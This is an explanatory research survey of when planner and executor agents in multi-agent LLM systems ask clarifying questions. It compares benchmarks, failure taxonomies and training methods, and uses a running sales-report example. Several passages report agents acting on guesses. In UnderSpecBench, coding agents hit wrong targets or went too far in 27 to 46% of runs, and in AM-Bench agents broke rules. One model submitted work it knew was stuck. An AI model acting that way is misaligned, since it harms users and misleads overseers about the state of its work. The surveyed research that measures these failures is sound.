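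Attaching the original task might not prevent this, because the user may have added details over several messages and the planner may have learned something from its tools before it divided the work. Yan's first principle is therefore to share the agents' full histories. Even then, two executors working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may have different styles. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", which can conflict. Yan's default was a single agent that does everything in sequence, with another model to condense the history if the job is very long.

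*The Specification Gap* (2026) tested a similar problem with two coding agents that shared a specification. The researchers gave one agent a habit of storing data in lists and the other a habit of using dictionaries. When the instruction was to add items to a named list, both agents used lists. When it was only "Publish positions", which left the choice of data structure open, each agent followed its own habit and their code didn't fit together.

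The same could happen with "last quarter". Suppose the planner leaves out the dates and each of the four executors independently takes the phrase to mean the calendar quarter with probability 0.9. The chance that all four agree is 0.9<sup>4</sup> + 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. Otherwise, parts of the note cover different months, which the planner may notice. Copies of one model would agree more often, but any mistake would probably be shared.

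The manager's words are therefore more useful with the planner's reading than without it. Each brief should state the dates to use and mark them as assumed. The executor should use those dates and report any conflict with the request, but it shouldn't choose new ones itself, because the other executors wouldn't know about the change.

Copying the planner's whole history to the executors gives them more context, including earlier messages from the manager. But if the history is 50,000 tokens long, four executors read 200,000 tokens before they start. The history also contains the step where the planner interpreted "last quarter" as July to September, and an executor that reads it may accept that interpretation without checking it. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns of a related mistake, in which a subagent inherits the conversation it is supposed to audit independently.

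Cognition found that a reviewer can do better with less context. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin, its coding agent, proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. The review works best when the reviewer hasn't seen the coding agent's context. It then has to reason backwards from the code, and can question things the coding agent accepted, including mistakes in the user's instructions. The coding agent, which knows what the user asked for, filters the reviewer's findings. These figures come from the company's own product, without a controlled comparison.

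A reviewer of the sales note could similarly start with only the note and ask why it covers July to September. That question might prompt the planner to check the calendar again, but the reviewer still wouldn't know what the manager meant.

In the same article, Yan kept both principles but softened the conclusion. Cognition now uses several agents in its products, but usually only one makes changes while the others advise or review. It has also built a hub-and-spoke system, described in *Devin can now manage Devins*, in which a coordinating Devin divides a job among other Devins. Each of them starts fresh, and the coordinator can send them context or corrections while they work.

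Making this system work took effort. Yan reports that the coordinating agents tended to give overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when they didn't know the code well, and to assume that the other agents knew what they knew. An executor's discoveries didn't reach the rest of the team by default. A planner that writes "July to September" without explanation is being too prescriptive and assuming that the executor knows what it knows.

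Using one agent avoids the problem of briefs. The agent that reads "last quarter" also queries the database, so it can revise its interpretation when it sees the fiscal calendar. The single agents in *Lost in Delegation* recovered from wrong guesses about new books in the same way. A single agent can still misread the request and find no reason to reconsider.

The loss from giving up the planner may be small. With Claude Opus 4.6, Bechard and colleagues' single agent completed 78.7% of tasks at $1.22 each, and the planner with its executor completed 78.8% at $1.41. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, the planner raised success from 72.7% to 74.8% but cost 43% more. Most of these tasks were short and the planner had only one executor, so the comparison doesn't cover large jobs that several executors could do in parallel.

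### When a guess is hard to undo

The case for acting is much weaker when the system can't undo an action. While the sales note is still a draft, the manager can fix a wrong quarter in a few minutes. If the planner has already emailed the note to the board, spotting the assumption no longer helps much. The planner can often prepare the note without asking and stop before sending it.

Stopping for approval isn't enough if the user can't see what the agent assumed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues imagine a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip, checks the price against the website, and tells the agent to buy. The price was valid for the request as written, but the agent had assumed that all the pupils lived in the state, so the group has to pay a surcharge on arrival. To prevent this, the agent would have had to mention residency before the purchase.

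Hidden preferences are another difficulty. Tang and colleagues built their planning problems around facts that only the user knows and that appear in neither the request nor the records. The manager may want this quarter's note to argue for closing an office, although the last four only reported figures. Searching would not reveal that, and the old notes would make the planner more confident in the wrong format. Stating an assumption helps only if the planner realises that the note's purpose is uncertain.

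A wrong assumption found only after a long unattended run can mean redoing much of the work, even when everything is reversible. If the executors work through the night and the manager reads the assumptions in the morning, the correction can take another night. Waiting for an answer could waste the night too. *AgentHabit* includes a further option, in which the agent asks and keeps working while it waits. The planner could send its question about the quarter at the start and work on its default until a reply arrives. If the manager answers within an hour, the system loses at most an hour's work, and if no answer comes, the manager still has a draft in the morning.

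## How much failure comes from questions nobody asked

People who agree that the sales planner should have asked may still disagree about how often such cases arise. Builders should spend their time on executors if misread requests cause one failure in fifty, but a clarification checkpoint may be the best improvement available if the share is one in three. Researchers have found some evidence that these failures are rare and some that they are common.

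### A label for failing to ask

The best-known count comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. Six experts first read 150 execution logs, or traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They noted what went wrong without using a prepared list of categories. Three annotators then labelled small batches separately and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.88). The resulting taxonomy has 14 types of failure.

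OpenAI's o1 then applied the labels to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a test comparing its labels with the experts', its kappa was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct.

One of the 14 types is "fail to ask for clarification", which means not requesting more information when the available data is unclear or incomplete. Its share is 6.8%. The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are apparently percentages of all labels, not of runs. A run can have several labels, and the average was 2.2 to 3.1 per run on three sets of tasks in one framework, AG2. If that held for all the runs, agents would have failed to ask in roughly 15 to 21% of them.

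The two measures can differ a lot. In 100 runs of ChatDev with a weak model, CodeLlama 7B, the label appeared in 16 runs but made up only 2% of all labels, because the agents made many other mistakes. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, it appeared in one of 100 runs.

We can't tell from either measure how often a missing question caused a failure. Cemri and colleagues found the label in 10% of ChatDev's successful runs and 5% of its failed ones. For another framework, MetaGPT, they found it in 8.3% of successful runs and 5.6% of failed ones. These percentages fit a sample of 30 runs per framework, in which case each represents a single run. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs of an IT troubleshooting agent. They list failing to ask as a "fatal" flaw, meaning one strongly associated with failed runs, especially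 for Granite and Llama models. But they give no figure for it, and the 310 runs used other models.

### The same failure under other names

MAST's label covers confusion between agents as well as planners that don't question their users. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants every song in their Spotify playlists rated five stars. The Spotify agent asks the supervisor for an access token, the supervisor searches the stored passwords, and the agents use a password as the token. The user's request was clear and the confusion arose between the agents, so a question to the user would probably have wasted time.

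Annotators can record a misread request under other labels. Suppose an annotator knows the manager wanted the fiscal quarter and must explain why the sales note covers July to September. Several labels would fit, depending on which part of the trace the annotator considers decisive.

| What the annotator focuses on | MAST label | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| The planner guessed the dates | Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
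| The note doesn't meet the manager's requirements | Disobey task specification | 11.8% |
| The team worked on a different comparison | Task derailment | 7.4% |
| The data executor saw the fiscal calendar and didn't mention it | Information withholding | 0.85% |
| The planner never checked the dates against the calendar | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |

If every case of disobeying the specification or derailment began with an unasked question, the total would be 26%, which is certainly too high. In one derailment, the problem asked what audience number Courtney had reported and stated that it was 48. The question needed no clarification, but the agents misread it and answered 8, the amount by which the report was off.

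A better answer from the user doesn't always help, either. When ChatDev wrote a version of the word game Wordle, its program chose from a fixed list of words. The researchers then changed the request to rule out a fixed list, but ChatDev still used one.

Some agents notice that information is missing and say so, but get no answer. In one run, the mathematics problem didn't state how much ribbon a character had. An AG2 agent explained that it needed this information, but the other agent kept telling it to continue. The paper classifies this run as "unaware of stopping conditions", so a count of failures to ask would leave it out, even though the mathematics problem was missing information.

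### Is the planner to blame?

*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) gives a low estimate of the planner's share of failures. In Park and Kwon's system, a planner sets one subgoal at a time and an executor chooses the actions to reach it. They examined failed episodes in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and attributed 2 of 54 failures (3.7%) to the planner's subgoals on familiar kinds of task and 4 of 68 (5.9%) on unfamiliar kinds. They conclude that improving the executor matters more in this setting.

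However, the setting favours the planner, which had learned from expert subgoals for the same environment and had no user to question. The planner also seems to matter more in other environments. Park and Kwon compared a planner trained on expert subgoals with one trained by reinforcement learning, using the same training method for the executor. Success on familiar ALFWorld tasks was 57.9% with the first planner and 56.2% with the second, but on TextCraft, a crafting game, it was 35.6% and 18.0%. A study of failures in TextCraft might therefore have attributed more of them to the planner.

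Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*. They built four hub-and-spoke systems, for deep research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, with GPT-4o as the planner and GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the executors. They tested the systems on several benchmarks and assigned each failure by hand to the planner (planning or routing errors) or to an executor (errors in using tools). On average, the planner was responsible for 67.7% of failures, ranging from 63.8% in the web-browsing system to 79.0% in the retrieval system.

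These figures are good evidence that planners can be the weak point, but they don't measure misread requests. The planners often failed late in the work. They lost track of what the executors had done, repeated steps, stopped too early or couldn't reconcile conflicting reports. A question to the user would have prevented few of these errors. Zhu and colleagues point out that a planner often compensates for an executor's mistake by changing the plan. This gives the planner more to do, and partly explains why it appears responsible for so many failures. In describing this analysis, they don't report the number of failures or how well the annotators agreed.

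Another experiment in the paper suggests that much of a planner's uncertainty comes from the executors. Zhu and colleagues measured how unsure the planner was about which of seven executors to call, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability it gives to executor *i*. *H* is 0 if the planner is certain and about 2.8 if all seven are equally likely. They fitted a curve to the changes in *H* during a run and interpreted one parameter, the size of the early swings, as the ambiguity or difficulty of the user's request. But when they replaced the executors' results with correct evidence, this parameter fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Better results from executors shouldn't make a request less ambiguous, so the parameter must largely reflect something else.

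### Wrong framings that persist

The largest contrast between failed and successful runs comes from a study of group discussions. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues analysed 3,211 discussions that ran for more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Most tasks outside programming used a debate format, in which three, five or seven agents answered a question independently, read one another's answers and could then revise their own, for up to five rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects.

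"Persistent wrong framing" appeared in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones. The researchers compared the 2,277 failed discussions that remained after they excluded programming tasks with 500 successful ones.

The label applies only when agents keep a flawed interpretation after someone has offered a correction or a rival interpretation, so this isn't evidence that misunderstood requests cause most failures. The planner's misreading in the sales example wouldn't qualify, because no executor suggests the fiscal quarter. It would qualify if the data executor objected to the dates and the planner ignored the objection.

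The association also doesn't show that keeping a wrong framing causes failure. A group that keeps one until the end will usually give a wrong answer, so the label partly describes the failure it is supposed to explain. Hard questions could lead to both the wrong framing and the wrong answer. The labels are also hard to compare because the model that labelled failed discussions was told they had failed, while the one that labelled successful discussions wasn't told the outcome. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large differences between the groups. The gap between 60% and 8% is probably too large to come from the labelling alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

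The label "question misinterpretation", which is closer to the sales example, appeared in 351 of the 3,211 failed discussions (11%). Another 764 (24%) contained an unsupported assumption or guess. Both belong to a broader group of reasoning and task-understanding errors, which occurred in 35% of failed discussions and 35% of successful ones. Agents in the successful discussions evidently recovered from many of these errors. But they had an advantage over executors, because each could see the question and the other agents' answers.

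Some of the discussions had a supervisor that could question the agents but not a user. The supervisor made the group's answer less likely to swing back and forth but didn't reduce failures overall. Retrieving evidence helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The studies count different things, so 6.8%, 67.7% and 60% can't be converted into estimates of the same quantity. Cemri and colleagues report shares of labels, Zhu and colleagues report shares of failed tasks, and Pitre and colleagues report shares of discussions. The audit behind AgentAsk counted errors in messages between agents, and Kim and colleagues' error amplification measured extra coordination effort.

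The tasks matter even more, because most benchmark tasks, like the problems used to test AgentAsk, leave little to ask about. For example, Cemri and colleagues' programming tasks included chess and Sudoku, whose rules are easy to find online. A planner that never asks questions can do well on such tasks.

Suppose a planner misreads 30% of ambiguous requests, and other faults independently cause 20% of all tasks to fail. If 2% of requests are ambiguous, as in a carefully written benchmark, about 3% of failed tasks will contain a misreading. With the same planner, that figure rises to 33% if 30% of requests are ambiguous, as they might be in an office.

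Better executors also raise this share. If other faults ruin only 5% of the office tasks, two thirds of the failures contain a misreading, even though the planner misreads no more requests than before. If other faults ruin 60%, the share is 14%. The systems Cemri and colleagues studied failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, mostly with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If newer models make fewer other mistakes but still don't ask for clarification, unasked questions now account for a larger share of failures than they did in that study.

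Finding the cause of a failure is difficult even with a complete trace. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, explains that an early error can spread from agent to agent until its origin is hard to find. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) made this a research problem called failure attribution, the task of identifying the parts of a system that directly led to a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems.

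Such annotations rely on the annotator's judgement about which error was decisive. In the sales example, the planner could have asked, the data executor could have reported the fiscal calendar, or the planner's final check could have included the dates. Any of these would have prevented the error in the note, but an annotator who has to name one agent and one step must choose one of the three.

Who&When Pro, a later benchmark by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem by creating the failures. As *ReCast* (2026) describes it, the researchers inserted a controlled error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed. They therefore knew the responsible agent and step in all 12,326 failed runs. Inserting the error gives much stronger evidence of cause than adding a label afterwards. But the researchers chose which errors to insert, so the collection can't show how often each one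 occurs in ordinary use.

### What a direct measurement would need

Researchers could measure how much failure comes from unasked questions by running the same requests, in complete and incomplete form, through the same hub-and-spoke system. They would also need a condition in which the planner can ask questions and gets accurate answers. Comparing these results with those of a single agent using the same model and tools would show how much of the failure comes from delegation. The table uses invented failure rates to illustrate the comparison.

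| Request | Planner with executors | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20% | 25% |
| Incomplete, no questions possible | 45% | 40% |
| Incomplete, questions answered | 28% | 30% |

Here the missing information adds 25 percentage points to the planner's failure rate and 15 to the single agent's, so delegation accounts for the extra 10. Asking questions removes 17 of the planner's 25 added points. The remaining 8 come from gaps the planner didn't ask about, answers it failed to pass on, or other problems caused by asking.

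The test would have to be fairly large. With 400 requests and one run of each per condition, the 10-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 points if the runs were independent. Reusing the same requests in every condition should narrow that margin, and repeated runs would help separate the effect of the request from chance.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. Pu and colleagues removed information from complete tasks, and Wen and colleagues compared complete and incomplete questions, but both used single agents. Feng and colleagues used a system with a planner and mainly compared asking with not asking.

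The requests should also come from ordinary work. Deleting details from benchmark requests shows how much harm a missing detail can do, but not how often people leave one out. Users could type their requests as usual and privately write down what they want before the system starts. Graders could then judge the result against a description that the planner hasn't seen.

For each failure, the researchers could correct the planner's misreading in the briefs, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the executors several times. If the sales note is usually right once the brief says August to October, the wrong dates caused the failure. If the note is still usually wrong, asking about the quarter would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

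## Whether planners can tell when to ask

Asking which quarter the manager meant would have prevented the error in the sales note, but the planner can ask only if it detects that "last quarter" has two meanings. It also has to recognise requests that need no question, because a manager who gets too many unnecessary questions will stop answering. Researchers have tried several ways to get a model to recognise when a question is needed.

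### Four ways to look for a gap

The simplest method is for the software to prompt the planner, before it writes any briefs, for a yes-or-no judgement on whether the request leaves out anything it needs. This takes only one short call, but every request leaves something out, so the answer may not depend on whether the quarter is unclear. A strict model may return yes because the manager didn't choose a font, while a confident one may return no because the sentence reads as complete.

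In a second method, the planner interprets the request five times, with some randomness, and records the dates, measure and region each time. It should compare only these entries, since two plans can use different charts and still agree on the quarter. If four attempts give July to September and one gives August to October, the planner can ask which dates the user means.

Sampling often fails to detect ambiguity when the model strongly favours one interpretation. If it picks the calendar quarter 90% of the time, all five attempts will agree 59% of the time, and the planner will miss the ambiguity. Twenty attempts would all agree only 12% of the time, but they would require four times as many model calls.

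The third method separates doubt about the request from doubt about the next action. A single confidence score of 60% could reflect a database that is hard to query or a quarter that is unclear, and the manager can help only with the quarter. A high score can also mislead, because the planner may be 95% sure that its query will return July to September without having considered whether those are the right months.

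Finally, the planner can estimate the value of information by checking whether *p* × *L* exceeds *c*. Only this method of the four accounts for the stakes, but it relies on the planner's own probabilities. If the planner estimates the chance of a misreading at 2% when it is really 30%, it will calculate an expected loss of 1.2 minutes, which is less than the 3 minutes a question takes, so it will not ask.

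### Scoring the request separately

Matsnev (2026) tested the third method in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. Matsnev used only a prompt because commercial providers often withhold the token probabilities and internal states that some other methods need, and because sampling at every step is slow.

At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and then scores its uncertainty about the request, *u*, from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the goal has exactly one correct solution. A score of 0.5 means at least one choice is open and the user probably has an unstated preference. A score of 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then names an action and gives its confidence in that action. If *u* is 0.5 or more, the action must be a request for clarification. A planner that followed this scale would ask about the sales request, because the manager surely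 has one of the two quarters in mind.

The experiment tested single agents, using five models, on simulated online shopping and household tasks. Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. An agent that asked about an incomplete task received the full instruction. For comparison, other agents gave only a confidence score for each action. Some of these agents kept the scores in their history, while others discarded them after each step.

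Recall and precision measure the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked, and precision is the share of tasks it asked about that were incomplete. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household tasks |
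|---|---|---|
| Confidence only, forgotten after each step | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Confidence only, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The separate score improved results a great deal, from a low starting point. An agent that asked about every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The new method barely beat that F1 on household tasks and fell well short of it on shopping tasks, where GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth or so of the incomplete ones. The method's decision to ask was right 68% of the time on household tasks, compared with about 50% for always asking, but on shopping tasks it was right no more often than always asking.

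Noticing more gaps didn't lead to more finished tasks. Across all the tests, average success was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the separate score, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.1's success fell more on a set of website tasks, from 32.1% to 19.2%. In the runs that failed only with the separate score, Matsnev found that the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the goal was clear and little on what to do. Matsnev concludes that models should learn to make this judgement in training instead of being given an extra instruction to make it.

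The cut-off of 0.5 is also arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.25 raised the household F1 slightly, to 0.71, and raising it to 0.75 cut the F1 to 0.50.

### The first tests on long tasks

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from the bug reports in a standard set of programming tasks. The models struggled to tell complete reports from incomplete ones, but interacting with a simulated user improved their results by up to 74%. Those models are now long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The study did show that an agent can make good use of answers even if it is poor at noticing when details are missing.

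In early 2026, Pu and colleagues measured how often newer single agents asked a question when a request lacked information. The rates varied as much by type of work as by model.

| Model | Tool-use tasks | Office tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
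| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking rarely isn't always a mistake, since agents could work out some of the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the programming tasks when it couldn't ask questions, the best result of the four models tested, and did no better when it could. GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% when it could ask. On the tool-use tasks, being able to ask raised both models' scores by 32 percentage points, although Sonnet asked in fewer runs and asked fewer questions in each.

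The same model could make both kinds of error. A judge model flagged 38% of GPT-5.2's runs with questions for asking too much and 21% for asking too little. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%.

### Gaps that appear once work begins

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot. They put three to five "blockers" in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A blocker is missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent can't guess. One database request mentioned "countries in the Middle East" without listing them, much as the manager wrote "European". Agents could find most blockers only by exploring the code or the database.

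Each agent worked alone and could question a simulated human. The human supplied a missing fact only if the question targeted a blocker, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The table compares how often agents succeeded within three attempts when they had all the information and when they had to ask for it. "Found" is the share of blockers they asked about, and "relevant" is the share of questions that targeted a blocker.

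| Model | Database: success | Found / relevant | Programming: success | Found / relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% → 5% | 14% / 55% | 67% → 2% | 24% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 17% | 23% / 54% | 67% → 1% | 27% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 35% | 59% / 36% | 85% → 5% | 36% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 39% | 61% / 54% | 69% → 9% | 35% / 26% |

Success fell so steeply partly because an agent had to resolve every blocker to pass, and even a moderate chance of missing each one makes failure likely when a request has several. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it has a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three. That is close to what Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

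In one class of failed runs, Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway 45% of the time. The GPT models more often acted on wrong beliefs and seldom noticed that anything was missing.

Instructions can change this behaviour a great deal. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up, tested commercial programming agents on the same tasks. OpenAI's Codex rose from 7% to 53% success, and from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per run, when it was given stern instructions that it must ask, a stricter rule against inferring answers from the code, and an extra tool for questions. Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15% success with its best set of instructions. How often a planner asks therefore depends on both the model and its set-up, and a builder can't assume that a prompt that works for one planner will work for another.

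Newer models do far better. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.6. These scores apparently cover success within three attempts on both kinds of task. The leaders now do about as well when they have to ask for information as Opus 4.6 did in the original paper when it was given everything it needed. The April 2026 results therefore understate what the best current models can do on these tasks, though most models listed still score below 65%.

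### Asking more when more is at stake

A planner should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents do this, using UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each task's instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared live one. The agents worked alone and without approval for each command.

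| Agent and model | Asked a question | Did only what was intended | Hit a wrong target or went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs were harmful, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Harmful runs made up 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs.

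Agents asked more often when the target was vague, which makes sense because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. They hardly responded to the stakes, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread. If planners behave the same way, a manager can't count on them to ask more questions just because the board will use the note to decide on a closure.

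Vague targets also caused most of the damage. When the agents acted, the share of runs that did only what the user intended fell from 67.9% with a precisely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest. Asking more often didn't clearly make the remaining actions safer. Claude Code with Haiku asked most often and DeepSeek-v4 hardly asked at all, yet both had about 1.3 harmful runs for each fully correct one. This comparison is rough because the models differ in skill. The study also doesn't give a clean count of needless questions, because declining to act was sometimes the safe choice.

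### Which gaps prompt a question

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examined which kinds of gap lead an agent to ask. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and each of the others left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Constraints are limits on what the agent may do, such as a ban on opening confidential files. The study ran five recent models in each of four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

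Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how answers would have affected the results. They replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the task with complete instructions. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and stayed within the original limits. With complete instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

| What was unclear | Runs with a question | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers |
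|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked most often when they had no goal, since they couldn't proceed without one. They rarely asked about limits. When the instructions left the limits out, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke a rule every time. Counting these violations against the agents is partly unfair, because an agent can't obey a rule it has never seen. But the sales planner faces the same difficulty. If the company forbids showing the board figures that finance hasn't audited, the planner can't learn this from the request and can finish the work without knowing it.

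The estimates are generous because they assume that one question recovers all the missing information. Even so, success stayed below half the rate for complete instructions, mainly because planners asked no question in most runs. Some of the questions they did ask were probably unnecessary, since 12 to 16% of runs with a question about an ambiguous goal or context succeeded without an answer.

How often the system asked questions also depended on the program around the model. NullClaw, one of the four programs, produced questions in 26.6% of incomplete runs, and the other three did so in 8.5 to 10.7%.

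### Why more questions can be worse

Because ask rates are this low, a builder might instruct the planner to ask about every request. Whether this helps depends on how many requests are ambiguous. The following comparison of three planners over 100 requests assumes that the manager loses an average of 18 minutes when the planner doesn't ask about an ambiguous request, as in the sales example, and that every question takes 3 minutes. The selective planner asks about 80% of the ambiguous requests and mistakenly asks about 10% of the clear ones.

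| Ambiguous requests | Never asks | Always asks | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 180 minutes | 300 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 30 of 100 | 540 minutes | 300 minutes | 201 minutes |

Always asking is better than never asking only if more than one request in six is ambiguous. The selective planner does best in both rows, although it misses a fifth of the ambiguous requests. The calculation makes the planner that always asks look better than it is, because it assumes that the manager reads every question carefully. After a week of unnecessary questions, the manager may approve whatever the planner suggests.

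Extra questions also tend to help less. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs, the agent asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Questions raised the average share of each task completed by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 points with the executive. The agent therefore got about two thirds of the benefit with 124 questions, and the 142 extra questions added about half as much each, on average.

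This makes the success of the stern instructions to Codex harder to interpret. Every task in that experiment had several blockers, so an agent that looked for missing details would always have some to find. The same instructions might produce many pointless questions on complete requests. HiL-Bench's F1 measure does penalise irrelevant questions. An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions scores only 0.145. But F1 weights every blocker equally, so a question about the chart's colours would count as much as one about the quarter if both were listed as blockers.

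Huang and colleagues accordingly advise developers to track what agents ask about, the outcomes and needless interruptions along with the rate of questions.

### Training agents to ask useful questions

Agents that ask for clarification can often ask about the right things. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eleven coding agents short, ambiguous programming problems and scored their questions. GPT-5-Coder's first reply covered 87% of the key points about what the user wanted and 66% of the missing technical conditions. Over a longer conversation, it recovered 95% of those conditions. Every problem was ambiguous, so the test doesn't show whether agents know when to ask.

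Training can improve both skills. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), giving it a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward for the share of blockers it found. Under the first two terms alone, asking a question increases the expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, which leaves room for a fair amount of over-asking. Even so, the model's questions became more relevant and more complete, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about missing information.

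Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, in *Asking What Matters* (April 2026), first worked out which questions to reward. They removed various kinds of information from bug reports and ran a coding agent on 700 of the edited reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed, using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one item over all combinations of the others. Details of the error, such as the message a program printed when it crashed, mattered most, followed by guidance on how to write the fix. The margins of error overlapped, so this ranking is uncertain.

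A question about something important is still useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete bug report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to concern things that a user could observe, while unanswerable ones often asked about the program's internal state. For the sales note, the planner could ask the manager, "Should a contract that our Paris office signed with a Moroccan customer count as European?" It shouldn't ask which country field to query.

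The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were relevant, answerable, varied and not redundant. CLARITI questioned a simulated user before a separate coding agent began work. The agent then resolved 36.8% of the incomplete reports, about as many as when GPT-5 wrote the questions. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. In their analysis, the researchers found that results often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because the extra answers filled the agent's context with material it couldn't use.

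CLARITI works where a planner's first checkpoint would be, so a builder could put a similar model in front of a planner. But its training rewarded questions about bugs, so a version for office requests would need its own evidence about which missing facts ruin a board note and which ones managers can supply.

### A separate agent to look for gaps

*Ask or Assume?* (2026) also separates the two jobs, using one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. On incomplete bug reports, the two-agent system resolved about 69% of the tasks, compared with 61% for a single agent doing both jobs, with both set-ups running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two-agent system asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

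The result suggests adding a separate detector when a planner is rewarded for producing a plan. Training on finished plans could encourage the planner to guess, because filling in July to September completes the plan, whereas asking a question leaves it unfinished. The detector, which has no plan to complete, could compare the manager's request with the planner's draft specification and mark each line that the request doesn't settle.

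Matsnev's results somewhat support this division, since agents that had to judge the request and do the task in one pass seemed to neglect the task. But the eight-point gain might come partly from the extra computation, or simply from having a second agent examine the problem. A detector that runs the same model as the planner may also share the planner's tendencies.

### From single agents to planners

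Nearly all this evidence comes from agents that did the whole job themselves. Two programming systems had a separate clarifier or detector, but neither study tested a planner that divides a request among several executors. Feng and colleagues tested such a planner and found that questions helped, but they had shortened every request, so their experiment can't show whether the planner would also have asked questions when nothing was missing.

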